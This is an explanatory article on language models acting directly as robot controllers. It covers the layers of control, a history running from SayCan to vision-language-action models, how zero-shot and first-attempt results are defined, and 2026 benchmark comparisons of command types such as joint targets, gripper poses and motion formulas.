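# Language models as low-level robot controllers: methods, first-attempt performance and limits

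## What it means for a language model to control a robot

A large language model (LLM), such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a neural network that has learned to produce text, mostly by training on an enormous quantity of it. Recent LLMs have also learned from images, so they can process what a camera sees. Since 2022 researchers have been connecting LLMs to robots, at first as planners that chose the next task and left the movement to other software. In 2026 a few general-purpose models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, became able to choose the movements too. Low-level control means choosing the robot's motion, such as where the gripper goes, how it turns or what a joint does, rather than only the order of its tasks.

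You usually can't tell from a video which of the two is happening, because in both cases someone types a request and an arm carries it out. The difference is which piece of software picked the motion, and the easiest way to see it is to follow one request down to the motors.

### One instruction, four layers

Suppose the request is "put the red block in the bowl" and the robot is a single arm on a table. At the highest level of control, the request breaks into subtasks: reach the block, grasp it, carry it over the bowl, let go. The controller chooses a new subtask only when the previous one finishes or goes wrong, so one decision every few seconds is enough.

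Each subtask then needs a series of poses for the gripper. A pose is a position together with an orientation, and roboticists call the gripper, or whatever hand or tool is at the end of the arm, the end-effector. A pose takes six numbers, three for position and three for orientation, and a seventh usually gives the opening of the fingers. For the red block, the gripper could start ten centimetres above the block with its fingers open and pointing down, move down around the block, close, rise, move to the bowl and open. How often the arm needs a new pose depends on the scene. The arm has no deadline for reaching a block that is lying still, but it does if the block is on a moving conveyor belt. Most neural networks built for this job update the target pose several times a second or faster.

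To reach a pose such as ten centimetres above a block, software must convert the pose into angles for the arm's joints, of which there are typically six or seven. This calculation is called inverse kinematics. It can have several solutions, and the software must pick one. For example, a flat arm with two 30 cm links can reach a target 30 cm forward and 30 cm to the left with its shoulder at 0° and elbow at 90°, or with its shoulder at 90° and elbow at −90°. A target 70 cm away has no solution because the arm is only 60 cm long. The calculation uses only geometry and no information about the objects being handled. In *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) connected GPT-6 Astra to simulated arms through software that does this calculation. If the model outputs an unreachable pose, the software returns an error message and the arm stays where it is. If the pose is reachable,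 the software plans a path and executes it at 25 joint positions a second.

At the lowest level of control, each motor must push hard enough to keep its joint on that path against gravity, friction and the weight of the block. A controller measures the joint's position, compares it with the target and adjusts the torque, commonly several hundred to a thousand times a second. Hardly anyone would use a language model for this on a table-mounted arm, but Berman, Ilie and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) tried having models drive the joints of legged robots directly. In *Claude plays robotics*, they estimated that real-time control would take about 83 commands a second, while the models they tested could issue one every two and a half to five seconds. Even with the simulator paused between commands, no model got the simulated humanoid up from a collapsed position. A table-mounted arm is far more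 forgiving because it doesn't fall over between commands.

A closed-loop controller observes the result of each action before choosing the next, while an open-loop controller plays out a fixed sequence without looking. A robot can run in closed loop at one layer and open loop at another. The motors of nearly any modern arm run in closed loop on their own joint angles. But if the program above them fixed every gripper pose from a single photograph, and somebody then nudges the block the arm is meant to grasp, the joints will still reach the commanded angles and the gripper will miss. People call an LLM controller closed-loop when the model gets a new observation after each motion and uses it to choose the next one. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, Astra received three new camera images after each motion, plus a line stating how far the gripper had landed from its target.

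A slow model in the pose layer can leave the arm idle for most of a task. In *On Agentic Manipulation Policies* (Bagherieh, Appiah Balaji and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 5.5 used a real arm to put a cube and a banana in a bowl, a task similar to the red-block request. It succeeded in all nine trials and took 182 seconds on average. The arm moved for 44 of those seconds and waited for the model for the other 138. π0.5, a network trained on robot recordings, also succeeded in all nine trials, in 26 seconds.

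### Who chooses the motion

A policy is anything that maps observations to robot actions, from a few lines of hand-written code to a neural network with billions of parameters. The history of language models in robotics is largely about where the policy was located, and for the first few years it was outside the language model.

Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, started from a practical annoyance. Tell a language model that you have spilled a drink and it may suggest a vacuum cleaner, which is no use to a robot that has none or can't operate one. Their system, SayCan, therefore gave the model a menu of ready-made skills, each with a short label such as "pick up the sponge" and a trained network to perform it. For every skill the system multiplied two probabilities:

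$$p(\text{label is the right next step} \mid \text{instruction}) \times p(\text{skill succeeds} \mid \text{current state})$$

For each skill, the language model supplied one factor and a separately trained network supplied the other. The network gave a low score to picking up a sponge that was out of view, even if picking it up would have been sensible. The robot ran the skill with the highest product, added its label to the text, and repeated the procedure until "done" scored highest.

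Over 101 instructions in a mock kitchen, SayCan picked a correct sequence of skills for 84% and the robot completed 74%. In a real kitchen, the figures were 81% and 60%. When the team added skills for opening and closing drawers, the plans were right for all 21 requests, but the robot carried out only a third of them. Ahn and colleagues also released a small tabletop version with coloured blocks and bowls. There the language model, GPT-3, wrote lines like "pick up the blue block and place it in the blue bowl", and another network found the spots to pick from and place on. For the red block, the LLM would therefore have written only the instruction, without controlling the arm's movements.

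Having the LLM write a program that calls ready-made perception and movement functions, an approach called code as policy, gave it more control over the details. The more influential step, in the following year, was to train the language model itself to produce movements. In *RT-2*, Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2023) took models that could already answer questions about pictures and trained them further on robot recordings, mixed with the original web material. They wrote each action as text, using eight whole numbers: one to say whether the task is finished, three for how far the gripper should shift, three for how it should rotate and one for the fingers. Every number except the stop signal takes one of 256 values. Lee (2026), in *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*, gives the example "1 128 91 241 5 101 127 217". The robot executes the numbers, the camera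 takes another picture, and the model produces the next string.

Brohan and colleagues called RT-2 a vision-language-action model, or VLA, and the term now covers all networks that turn camera images and an instruction into motions. "Trained robot policy" is the broader term for any neural network that learned to output motions from robot data. According to Lee, RT-2's robot data came from 13 robots, which people steered by remote control through more than 130,000 demonstrations over 17 months. Training on web material as well let RT-2 act on concepts missing from the robot data. When asked to move a can of Coke to Taylor Swift, for example, the robot moved it towards a photograph of her. Brohan and colleagues state that RT-2 learned no new motions from the web material, only new uses for the ones in its recordings. The largest version also ran at one to three commands a second.

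So robotics settled into a division of labour in which a fast system, usually a VLA or something like it, moves the robot, and a slow system, usually a language model, decides what should happen. Zhang and colleagues call these "System 1" and "System 2", borrowing the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's terms. Some researchers tried to do without a trained System 1, including in a 2023 attempt in which GPT-4 wrote out whole gripper trajectories, but this approach remained outside the mainstream. According to *Robot-Use Agents* (Isola, 2026), the common view was that language models were too slow for full control and too poor at reasoning about space and physics.

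As late as July 2026, most evidence suggested that language models could not reliably control robots directly. Berman and colleagues had a range of models steer a simulated arm through kitchen chores, such as setting a plate on a stove, without help from a trained policy. The best model, Claude Mythos Preview, completed 5.5% of its attempts, and many completed none, although newer models got further into the task before failing.

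On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and demonstrations spread within days. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, lists some of them, from slicing cucumbers to driving a car round a parking lot. Zhang and colleagues made the first comparison against a full field, using RoboDojo, a simulated benchmark of 42 tabletop tasks. Astra ranked above all 40 publicly listed trained policies, with an average success rate (the share of trials that meet the full criterion, with no partial credit) of 22.48%. Its immediate predecessor, GPT-5.5, reached 0.88% with exactly the same software, so what a language model could do with a robot in September 2026 depended heavily on the model. In November Bagherieh and colleagues reported 104 successes in 108 trials on real arms, using Opus 5.5. *AgentRoboCritic* (2026), an analysis from the same month of models controlling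 robots directly on 12 benchmarks, still listed grasping and alignment among the bottlenecks.

Isola compares a language model controlling a robot to a puppeteer. The model runs in a data centre, has not been tuned to a particular body, and uses the robot as a tool, as it would a calculator or a web browser. A VLA, by contrast, usually needs training data from the embodiment it will control (a body with its particular joints, sensors and gripper) or from a similar one. If Isola is right, the large change is that a general model can try to use any robot with an internet connection, more than that any one robot improves. Isola concedes that robots controlled this way perform far worse than dedicated systems.

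### The language model as the policy

"The model controls the robot" could describe nearly all of this history, so Zhang and colleagues define "LLM as policy" by two rules. No learned policy may operate between the language model and the robot, and the model's weights must stay fixed, with no robot-specific or task-specific fine-tuning for the evaluation. Inverse kinematics is allowed because it is a geometric calculation with no learned component. A model fine-tuned to turn observations into robot actions is a vision-language-action model (VLA), however much general knowledge it started with.

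Jia, Lin and colleagues work from much the same idea, and their notation makes the contrast with a VLA easy to see. In *Agent as Policy for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) they write the model's choice at step *k* as

$$u_k \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid g, I, H_k, W_k)$$

Here *u* is the next tool call, which may request a picture or move the gripper. It depends on the model's weights θ, the task *g*, the documented interface to the robot *I*, the conversation and results so far *H*, and the files the model has saved in its workspace *W*. Engineers make a VLA by changing θ with robot data. When they use an LLM unchanged, all information about the particular robot and table has to come through the other four terms. The harness is the software that supplies this information (prompt, tools, camera feeds, memory, checks). Nearly all the engineering goes into the harness because the weights are fixed.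 Berman and colleagues found that the interface and the robot's body affected a model's score as much as the choice of model did.

Applied strictly, the two rules exclude some impressive work. Berman and colleagues also ran a version in which a VLA proposed each motion and the language model accepted, edited or replaced it. This raised success a great deal, but it breaks the rule against a learned policy in the path. Zhang and colleagues had Astra write a program that played the piano with two simulated hands, sending joint commands 20 times a second. They treated that result separately because the program, not the model, was choosing the motions. In the main test, they gave Astra no "pick" or "place" command, because such commands would do part of the task for it. They also gave it no privileged state, which means exact object positions or similar facts that are available in a simulator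 but that a real robot would have to sense.

The survey *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026) draws the line more loosely and includes systems that reuse and refine saved skills under "LLM as Policy". *LEAP* (2026), a paper on verifiable robot control, gives a more practical test based on what each system outputs. A VLA outputs a chunk of actions from its weights, an agent harness outputs one call at a time, and a code policy outputs one program. By that test, Jia and colleagues' system is an agent even though it constantly writes code, because the model receives each result before deciding what to do next.

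### What "single-shot" can mean

Claims about these systems often use the terms "zero-shot", "one-shot" or "first try", which people conflate as "single-shot". A zero-shot result is one the model reaches without task-specific training or an example of the task. A one-shot result is one it reaches after seeing a single example, with its weights unchanged. First-attempt success means the robot did the job on its first physical try, with no earlier practice run and nobody resetting the table. A zero-shot or one-shot system may succeed on its first try or need several.

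One RoboDojo task, press_by_number, shows how far the figures can drift apart. Zhang and colleagues ran Astra once on each of ten layouts with no example, and it succeeded on five. They then showed it one solved example from a different layout. With the example as pictures and gripper poses it succeeded on seven of the ten, and with the example as a written description on eight. All three are first-attempt figures, since every layout got one episode. Now imagine an operator who resets the table after a failure, allows the system with no example three tries per layout, and counts a layout as solved if any of them works. If each try had an independent 50% chance, about 88% of layouts would count. So the same model on the same task could honestly go on a slide as 50%, 70%, 80% or 88%. (Ten episodes are too few to show that the example helped, and over all 34 tasks in that experiment examples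 lowered the success rate.)

In practice, studies use these terms differently. Bagherieh and colleagues use "zero-shot" to mean both a single attempt and no demonstrations or practice. A single attempt can also include several grasps. In their real-world trials, when the arm hit the table and its safety reflex stopped it, the model could request a restart, and the episode still counted as one attempt. Jia and colleagues also describe their results as zero-shot, but two of their five groups of tasks, assembling parts and folding a towel, used a video of the job as the instruction, which is closer to one-shot by the definitions above. The painting of the Golden Gate Bridge that helped make Astra well known in September was the fifth version, Williams reports. Retries can also account for most of an apparent advance. When Berman and colleagues had successive Claude models balance a pendulum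 and play a pinball-like game, average scores were similar on the first try, and most of the newer models scored higher on later tries.

"Zero-shot" describes what the testers did, so a model tested this way may still have seen similar tasks, or even the benchmark, in pretraining. Astra's prompt on RoboDojo contained a description of each task and its scoring stages, taken from the benchmark's own wiki, along with general advice such as using an idle wrist camera to get a better view. OpenAI has not published Astra's pretraining data, which may well include robot code, robotics papers and descriptions of the benchmark itself. Zhang and colleagues call contamination of this kind "unquantified rather than ruled out", which seems right for any model whose training data is secret. Because the pendulum and other textbook control problems turn up often in pretraining data, Berman and colleagues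 built a pinball game, TwinFlipper, to test models on a task none had seen. Every model did badly when choosing the flipper commands directly. That might be because the game was new to them, but it is also chaotic and fast, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

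## Choosing which commands the model issues

Anyone who connects a language model to a robot must decide what kind of command the model may send. The options range from setting the force in every motor to choosing "pick up the block" from a menu. Detailed commands require the model to get more physics and geometry right, while coarse ones limit the robot to what engineers have already built. *RoboHarness* (2026), a paper on software for robot agents, includes a short proof that each added layer of convenience can shrink the set of motions the model can produce but never expand it. Joint commands cover every motion the robot is capable of, and a menu covers the fewest. In practice, a model that could produce any motion may produce hardly any useful ones, and most experiments on command types are about this difference between possible and useful motions.

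### Torques and joint targets

The most detailed command is a torque, or turning force, for each motor. Software only passes the number on, so the model has to work out everything else. To hold a 1 kg object still 60 cm out to the side, a shoulder motor needs about 5.9 newton-metres, and at 30 cm it needs half that, not counting the weight of the arm. The required torque changes constantly as the arm moves, and a late correction lets the arm sag or swing. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, notes that torque control makes the policy responsible for stabilising the robot and meeting the controller's deadlines. Even researchers who train networks on robot data seldom use torques for manipulation. *Demystifying Action Space Design for Robotic Manipulation Policies* (2026) attributes this to the number of values and the amount of training data that such networks need.

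With joint targets, the model names an angle for each joint and a simple feedback rule on the robot finds the torque:

$$\tau = K_p\,(q_{\text{target}} - q) - K_d\,\dot q$$

Here *q* is the measured angle, $\dot q$ is how fast it is changing, and engineers tune the two constants. The first term pulls the joint towards its target like a spring and the second damps the movement.

The model still has to do the geometry. The flat arm from the previous section has two 30 cm links. With its shoulder at 0° and its elbow at 90°, its gripper is 30 cm forward and 30 cm to the left. To move the gripper 5 cm further forward, the model must turn the shoulder to 0.8° and the elbow to 79.6°. To move it 5 cm to the left instead, the model must turn the elbow to the same angle but the shoulder to 9.6°. A real arm has six or seven joints, and the relation between their angles and the camera image is much harder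 to guess. On a legged robot, each joint also affects the balance of the whole body.

The broadest evidence on language models as low-level controllers comes from the July 2026 tests by Berman and colleagues. They tested twelve models from five companies on toy problems such as a pendulum, on simulations of a four-legged Unitree Go2 (12 joints), a Unitree G1 humanoid (29 joints) and a Franka Panda arm (seven joints), and informally on a real Go2. They compared four interfaces, in which the model chose each low-level action itself, wrote a control program, trained a new policy by trial and error, or steered an already trained policy. For the toy problems and legged robots, they paused the simulator while the model composed its answer, so those scores are closer to an upper bound than to what a real robot would achieve. They let the clock run in the arm tests because an arm bolted to a table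 can stay still while the model responds. All twelve models predate GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, which greatly reduces what we can still conclude from the arm results.

When Claude Opus 4.6 chose each action directly, it could keep the quadruped balanced but couldn't make it stand up. Writing programs worked better. Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview each wrote one that set the torques and balanced the robot for nearly two seconds, which Berman and colleagues considered long enough to show stable balance. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 wrote similarly strong programs but did far worse when they drove the motors themselves. However, only a few models balanced the robot robustly on their first attempt, and when the starting positions included lying on its back, Opus 4.6 never got it to stand. The humanoid was harder to control. From Opus 4 to Opus 4.7, models got somewhat better at keeping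 it upright from a standing start, but none could make it stand up.

The arrival of Astra doesn't seem to have changed this much. The Galbot Team (2026), in *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies*, had Astra write motion plans for a simulated G1, which a trained network then tried to follow. Each plan covered half a second and contained 1,625 numbers, including the position and speed of all 29 joints at 25 moments. Astra made five successive attempts at one obstacle course, carrying notes from each to the next, and never reached the goal. On the fifth, the robot stayed upright for 30 seconds, travelled 3.8 metres and stopped 6.5 metres short. A network trained to generate such plans finished the same course in 13 seconds. This is only one course, but the failures show that a plan can keep every joint angle within its limits and still describe a movement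 that no body could make.

Controlling a hand with many fingers poses the same difficulty on a smaller scale. The Galbot Team gave Astra direct control of the 16 joints of a simulated hand that was already holding a cylinder, and asked it to shift the cylinder to a new position. Astra succeeded from one of five starting states, while a network trained on that task succeeded from four of five. Astra never dropped the cylinder in those runs, but it rarely managed to release and reposition some fingers while the others kept their grip.

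### Gripper poses

If the model commands poses, inverse kinematics computes the joint angles. The model still has to decide where the gripper goes, which way it faces, when the fingers close, and how to avoid knocking things over on the way. Poses fit well with camera images because the objects in a picture have positions in the same space as the gripper. They also transfer between robots, since a point 10 cm above a block is the same target for any arm that can reach it. According to *Physical AI*, the drawback is that other software still has to prevent collisions.

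In 2023, most researchers assumed that language models had too little exposure to physical interaction to choose such poses. Kwon, Di Palo and Johns (2024) tested that assumption with GPT-4 in *Language Models as Zero-Shot Trajectory Generators*. They wrote a single prompt for all tasks, with no examples and no ready-made motions. GPT-4 called a separate object detector instead of processing the images itself. The detector returned a three-dimensional box around each requested object, and GPT-4 used those boxes to write Python code that generated a dense sequence of poses. Each pose had three numbers for position and one for rotation about the vertical axis, and separate commands opened and closed the gripper. A real Sawyer arm then carried out the sequence without further camera input.

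Kwon and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 30 everyday tasks from recent robotics papers, such as putting an apple in a bowl and unplugging a charger, with five trials per task. They report that it did well on most of them. In a simulated version that supplied exact object positions, and so did not test perception, GPT-4 averaged 57.3%. Code as Policies, an earlier system with 77 worked examples in its prompt and a set of ready-made motions, averaged 22.0%.

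Wrong gripper poses caused 48.3% of the failures on the real robot, and mistakes in the plan caused 25.9%. GPT-4 always tried to grip a bowl at its centre first, where there is nothing to hold, and in one run it needed three attempts to try the rim. Bowls were still a problem in *Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), where Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon chose gripper targets in simulation. All four scored zero at stacking bowls, mostly because they ran out of steps after repeatedly failing to grasp the rim. They scored between 86% and 99% on following instructions.

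Berman and colleagues also used gripper commands for their kitchen chores, which came from the LIBERO benchmark. The model sent seven numbers for each movement, then received a picture and force readings from the gripper. It never received object coordinates. Each model made five attempts at each of 40 tasks. Mythos Preview did best, succeeding in 11 of its 200 attempts (5.5%) without the visual aids that raised its score in other tests.

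To see where attempts failed, Berman and colleagues scored intermediate stages such as touching and grasping the object. Opus 4.6 was much more likely than Opus 4 or 4.1 to guide the arm to the right object, touch it and grasp it, although grasps were still fairly rare. Mythos Preview completed more tasks than Opus 4.6 even though it touched and grasped objects less often, apparently because it made fewer mistakes that needed correcting.

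For arms, these figures were out of date within two months, when Astra topped the RoboDojo ranking using pose commands in tests by Zhang and colleagues. RoboDojo and LIBERO scores can't be compared directly because the tasks differ. But GPT-5.5 had almost no success on RoboDojo with the same commands, which suggests that the commands were already usable but the older models couldn't use them well.

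How well choosing poses works depends on the task. The Galbot Team had Astra choose every pose and recorded 49 successes in 50 trials on ten RoboLab tasks, which mostly involved picking up and placing objects with one arm. Astra succeeded in 13 of 50 trials on ten RoboDojo tasks, chosen largely because a trained policy did badly on them. Many of the RoboDojo tasks involve two arms, careful contact or soft objects, and a pose does not specify how hard to press.

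### The parameters of a motion formula

Wiping a plate or swinging an object around a bottle takes a curved movement. A model could list dozens of poses along the curve, or it could set a few numbers in a formula that draws it. Dai, Christie and colleagues (2026), in *Language Movement Primitives*, chose the formula. They use the dynamic movement primitive, an established tool in robotics, which describes how one quantity, such as the gripper's height, travels from its start to its goal:

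$$T^2\ddot\xi = \alpha\big(\beta(g-\xi) - T\dot\xi\big) + f$$

The quantity is ξ, its goal is *g*, and *T* sets the duration. Without the last term, this is a damped spring that pulls ξ to the goal and stops there. The term *f* is an extra push that bends the path:

$$f = z\,\frac{\sum_i w_i\,\psi_i}{\sum_i \psi_i}, \qquad z = e^{-\gamma (t/T)^3}$$

Each ψ is a smooth bump centred on a different moment of the movement, and its weight *w* sets how strongly the path bends around that moment. The factor *z* starts at 1 and fades towards zero, so that the spring wins in the end and the gripper arrives at its goal whatever weights the model picked. (After time *T*, the fade stops changing.)

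A gripper has to carry a banana 40 cm sideways to a plate, over a 7 cm cup that stands halfway. In this example, α = 20, β = 5, γ = 5 and *T* = 4 seconds. The sideways goal is 40 cm and all the sideways weights are zero, so the spring alone moves the gripper across. The height has the same start and goal, so with zero weights the banana would hit the cup. If every height weight were 20 and the push never faded, the spring would settle at 20/(αβ) = 20/100 = 0.2 metres above the goal. Because the push fades, the gripper is about 10 cm up when it passes over the cup, peaks at about 17 cm after 1.6 seconds, and is still 2 cm above its goal at 4 seconds before sinking to about a millimetre above it. Halving the weights would halve these heights, so the gripper would be only 5 cm up at the cup and would hit it.

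In Dai and colleagues' system, GPT-5.2 supplies the weights for five quantities: the three directions of movement, rotation about the vertical axis and the opening of the gripper. It also sets the height above the target object and the angle at which the movement should end. Separate models split the job into steps and locate the objects, and ordinary software solves the equation and follows the curve. This setup suits an arm working from above a table, but a gripper that also tilts would need more parameters.

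Dai and colleagues tested their formula-based system on a real arm, with 31 tasks and five trials of each. Its first-attempt success rate was 54%, compared with 35% for Kwon and colleagues' approach, re-run with GPT-5.2 and the same object detection, and 28% for π0.5 after further training on five demonstrations per task. The formula-based system reached 65% when a person could correct each step in words up to three times, with the table reset before each retry. The paper's abstract reports the 65% figure, but the other systems received no corrections, so 54% against 35% is the fairer comparison.

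Results varied widely between tasks. The formula beat the older approach at wiping a plate, 80% to 0%. But it never succeeded at drawing a circle or a five-pointed star, while the older approach, which writes code for the shape, succeeded every time. A few smooth bumps probably describe five sharp corners poorly. The formula copes better with moving objects because its goal is a separate number, which tracking software can update during the movement without calling the language model. On five tasks with moving objects, the system succeeded 48% of the time, compared with 8% for π0.5 and 0% for the approach of Kwon and colleagues.

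### Menus of motions, and speeds for robots that walk

When the model picks commands from a menu, it chooses only what to do next, and software or a trained network handles the rest. SayCan's list of trained skills was a menu, and so is a set of functions for picking, placing and pressing. The items can also be small movements, such as "one step left" or "one step up". The model then still plans the route but gives up precision. A menu works for an arm if it covers the job, but the model has to do without any motion that isn't on it.

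For legged robots, the model usually sends continuous values for speed and turning rate, and a trained walking policy moves the legs. In *Language-Guided Hierarchical Locomotion for Small-Scale Bipedal Robots* (2026), the language model outputs only forward, sideways and turning speeds. The prompt maps "slowly" to 0.25 metres a second, plain "walk forward" to 0.30 and "fast" to 0.35, and a trained network turns the three speeds into targets for 14 joints. The network also accepts keyboard commands, so the language model takes the place of a human operator.

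When a language model sets only a walking robot's speed and turning rate, a trained policy moves the legs, so the setup no longer strictly meets the "LLM as policy" definition. But this arrangement works for walking robots. When Berman and colleagues let models steer the simulated Go2 this way, Mythos Preview scored 54 out of 100 across eleven navigation tasks. That is far from reliable, but the problem was now that the robot got lost, rather than that it fell over.

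The same applies to humanoids. In one Galbot Team study, Astra sent walking speeds, or a few target positions for the pelvis and wrists, to trained controllers that coordinated the body. Its average score over the 30 HumanoidBench tasks beat the published results of three reinforcement-learning methods, but it had access to privileged state and reached the benchmark's target on only six tasks. In another study, Astra completed 50 of 60 trials of picking up, carrying and handing over objects. It worked without exact object positions and used written guidance that it had refined after earlier trials. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* describes a related system, HumanCLAW, in which the model picks one whole-body skill from a menu for every half second of movement.

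### The same model with six kinds of command

Most of these studies differ in robot, task and model at once, so they can't show how much the command type matters. *RUIBench* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) varied only the command type. Opus 5.5 and Astra attempted 30 simulated tasks for one or two arms, issuing one command per arm in each reply. A "relative shift" moves the gripper by an amount the model chooses, a "fixed step" moves it by a preset amount, and an "image point" is a spot in the camera picture that software converts into a position.

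| Command | Opus 5.5: success | Opus 5.5: median replies | Astra: success | Astra: median replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint targets | 66.0% | 35 | 70.0% | 32 |
| Relative shift | 62.7% | 31 | 66.0% | 23 |
| Fixed step | 45.3% | 37 | 72.0% | 38 |
| Gripper pose | 75.3% | 29 | 74.7% | 23 |
| Image point | 61.3% | 28 | 64.0% | 20 |
| Ready-made skill | 73.3% | 19 | 74.0% | 16 |

Both models did best with poses. Ready-made skills were barely behind and cost less, at about a dollar per attempt. Joint targets also worked surprisingly well, but every version of the test included tools for planning grasps and motions and for checking whether the arm could reach a point, so the models may not have done all the geometry themselves. After fine-tuning on 300 example runs for each kind of command, a much smaller model, Qwen3.5-4B, succeeded 12.7% of the time with joint targets and 46.7% with poses.

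The table also shows that the best command depends on the model. Fixed steps were by far the worst option for Opus 5.5 but lowered Astra's success rate only slightly, though Astra needed the most replies with them. On tasks that need careful contact, such as inserting a graphics card, ready-made skills were Opus 5.5's best option, at 70%, and Astra's worst, at 47%. Bai and colleagues found that the ranking changed again on a real arm, where small errors made frequent correction more valuable. If the choice matters for a particular robot, it's worth testing two or three commands on it.

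Engineers can also combine command types. In *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (2026), the model controls a pair of arms with many-fingered hands by setting a pose for each wrist and 16 joint angles for each hand. On a real arm it can choose between straight-line gripper moves, joint moves and grasps with controlled force. As a starting point, the evidence up to November 2026 supports these choices:

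| Robot and job | What the model should command | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Arm, picking up and placing objects | Gripper poses | Software handles the joint angles. Poses did best for both models tested by Bai and colleagues, and Astra succeeded in 49 of 50 RoboLab trials with them. |
| Arm, wiping or curving around obstacles | Weights and goal of a motion formula | A few numbers shape the whole curve, and the gripper still ends at its goal. Dai and colleagues reached 54% against 35% for generated lists of poses. |
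| Arm, routine job that existing skills cover | A menu of skills | It needs the fewest replies, so it is cheapest, but the robot can do nothing outside the menu. |
| Arm with a many-fingered hand | A pose for the wrist, with a trained policy for the fingers where one exists | Fingers must let go and take hold again while others keep their grip, which Astra seldom managed through joint commands. |
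| Quadruped or other walking robot | Speed and turning rate, sent to a trained walking policy | Balance needs corrections much faster than a language model can reply. Direct control could not make the quadruped stand even with the simulator paused. |
| Humanoid | Speed and turning rate for walking, and a few pelvis and wrist targets for reaching, all sent to a trained whole-body controller | No model tested in July 2026 could stand the G1 up, and Astra's detailed joint plans failed on all five attempts in September. |

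## Turning an instruction into a definite physical goal

Whichever kind of command the model sends, it has to work out what result the robot should produce before it can choose any pose. Everyday instructions leave most of this unstated. "Put the glass on the table" names two objects and a relation between them, and a person who hears it fills in the rest without noticing.

### What the sentence leaves out

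Suppose two identical tumblers stand on a kitchen counter, each 300 g, 12 cm tall and 6 cm wide. To move one to the table, an arm with a two-finger gripper needs at least the following values, none of which are in the instruction.

| What is missing | What the robot needs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Which glass | One object out of those in view | The left tumbler |
| Where it is | Three coordinates | 42 cm forward, 10 cm left, base at counter height |
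| Where to hold it | A height on the glass and a direction of approach | 6 cm up, from the side |
| How hard to grip | A finger opening and a force | Open to 8 cm, then close with 5 newtons |
| Where exactly to put it | Two coordinates on the table and the height of its surface | 15 cm from the edge, surface at 74 cm |
| Which way up | An orientation and a tolerance | Base down, within 5° |
| How gently | A lowering speed and a release height | 5 cm a second, release within 2 mm of the surface |
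| In what order | Anything that must happen first | Move the plate out of the way |
| What counts as finished | A condition that software or a person can check | Glass standing still, fingers clear of it |

Several of these values depend on facts the speaker never thinks about. If μ is the coefficient of friction between the finger pads and the glass, each of the two fingers has to press with a force *N* large enough that

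$$2\mu N \ge mg$$

With dry pads and a friction coefficient μ of 0.4, each finger must press with 3.7 newtons to hold the empty tumbler. The force needed rises to 6.1 newtons with 200 g of water in the tumbler, and to 12.3 newtons if the outside is also wet and μ drops to 0.2. Too much force may crack the glass. A tumbler dropped from 2 cm hits the table at 0.63 metres a second, and one dropped from 2 mm hits it at 0.2 metres a second. If the tumbler's centre of mass is 6 cm up, it falls over if released at a tilt of more than about 27°.

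The values missing from an instruction have to come from different sources. Camera images can supply positions, and a language model can infer from general knowledge that a glass stands on its base. But neither source shows which of two identical tumblers the speaker wants, so a more capable model could not work it out either.

Instructions for bigger jobs leave out whole decisions as well as numbers. Researchers at Caltech and Stanford connected GPT-6 Astra to a Unitree G1 humanoid through HomeBody, a system with a memory of the room and a library of reusable motions. 凤凰网's *加州理工学院联合斯坦福推具身系统，让GPT-6 Astra帮人干活了* (2026), a Chinese news report, points out that cleaning a kitchen means deciding what to keep, what to throw away and where each thing belongs. In the team's video, the robot gathered bags of coffee on the counter and threw out a milk carton. The report describes it as the designated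 carton, so somebody had apparently chosen it for the robot. The report gives no success rate.

### Misread words, wrong objects and bad grips

When a model misreads an instruction, the robot competently does the wrong job. Told to put the glass by the sink, for example, it puts the glass in the sink. The error is in the model's plan before the arm moves. It tends to recur when you rearrange the table, but a clearer instruction removes it. Having the plan in writing helps. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, every motion command had room for a note in which Astra recorded what it observed and why it was making the move.

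When a model picks the wrong object, its plan names the correct one, such as the left tumbler, but its target coordinates belong to another. This error usually appears and disappears as the objects move, because it depends on what the camera can see. Leading models seem to make it fairly rarely in simple scenes. In *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, Toropov (2026) reports a test on a real two-armed robot in which Astra succeeded in 90% of attempts at a hard object-selection task, compared with 30% for conventional control software. Toropov's employer, Toloka, sells AI data services and ran this small test itself.

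The third failure is gripping the right object by the wrong part. It is harder to spot from the plan, which can be entirely correct. The object slips or stays put, and the model tries much the same grip again. Roboticists use the word affordance for what an object's shape lets you do with it, such as lifting a pan by its handle. In 2023, Kwon and colleagues recorded that GPT-4 tended to grab bowls by the middle, which is an affordance error.

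A robot can also fail without making any of the three errors. Zhang and colleagues show an episode of make_kong, a RoboDojo task based on the tile game mahjong, in which Astra correctly selected the tile that matched its opponent's play. But Astra completed none of its 50 attempts at the task, while the best trained policy completed 90%. A better instruction would probably have changed little here. Zhang and colleagues caution that such failures could come from missing physical knowledge, poor perception or the command interface, and their tests don't distinguish between these causes.

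### The pot test

The clearest example of a grip problem is the pot-holding task in RoboColiseum, a simulated benchmark on which Huang and colleagues tested four models in October 2026. With only the benchmark's original instruction, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives partial credit, Astra 0.41, GPT-6.1 Sol 0.23 and Gemini 4 Argon zero.

In a separate case study, Huang and colleagues compared two of Astra's runs at the pot task. With the original instruction, its grippers approached the pot at poor angles. With explicit advice on how to grasp and handle the pot, it took the pot by its handles with both hands and held it more steadily. Astra could surely have explained in writing how to lift a pot, so the advice probably helped the model use knowledge it already had when choosing a pose.

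This is one pair of runs with no success rate, and the advice covered several things at once, so it isn't clear which words helped. A press account, 华尔街见闻's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, gives "hold the pot handles" as an example of the hint and says the robot then lifted the pot perfectly straight, a stronger claim than Huang and colleagues make. Still, a second experiment of theirs also suggests that such advice helps. Astra completed seven of ten other tasks instead of nine when they removed the description of the gripper and the general advice on contact from its prompt.

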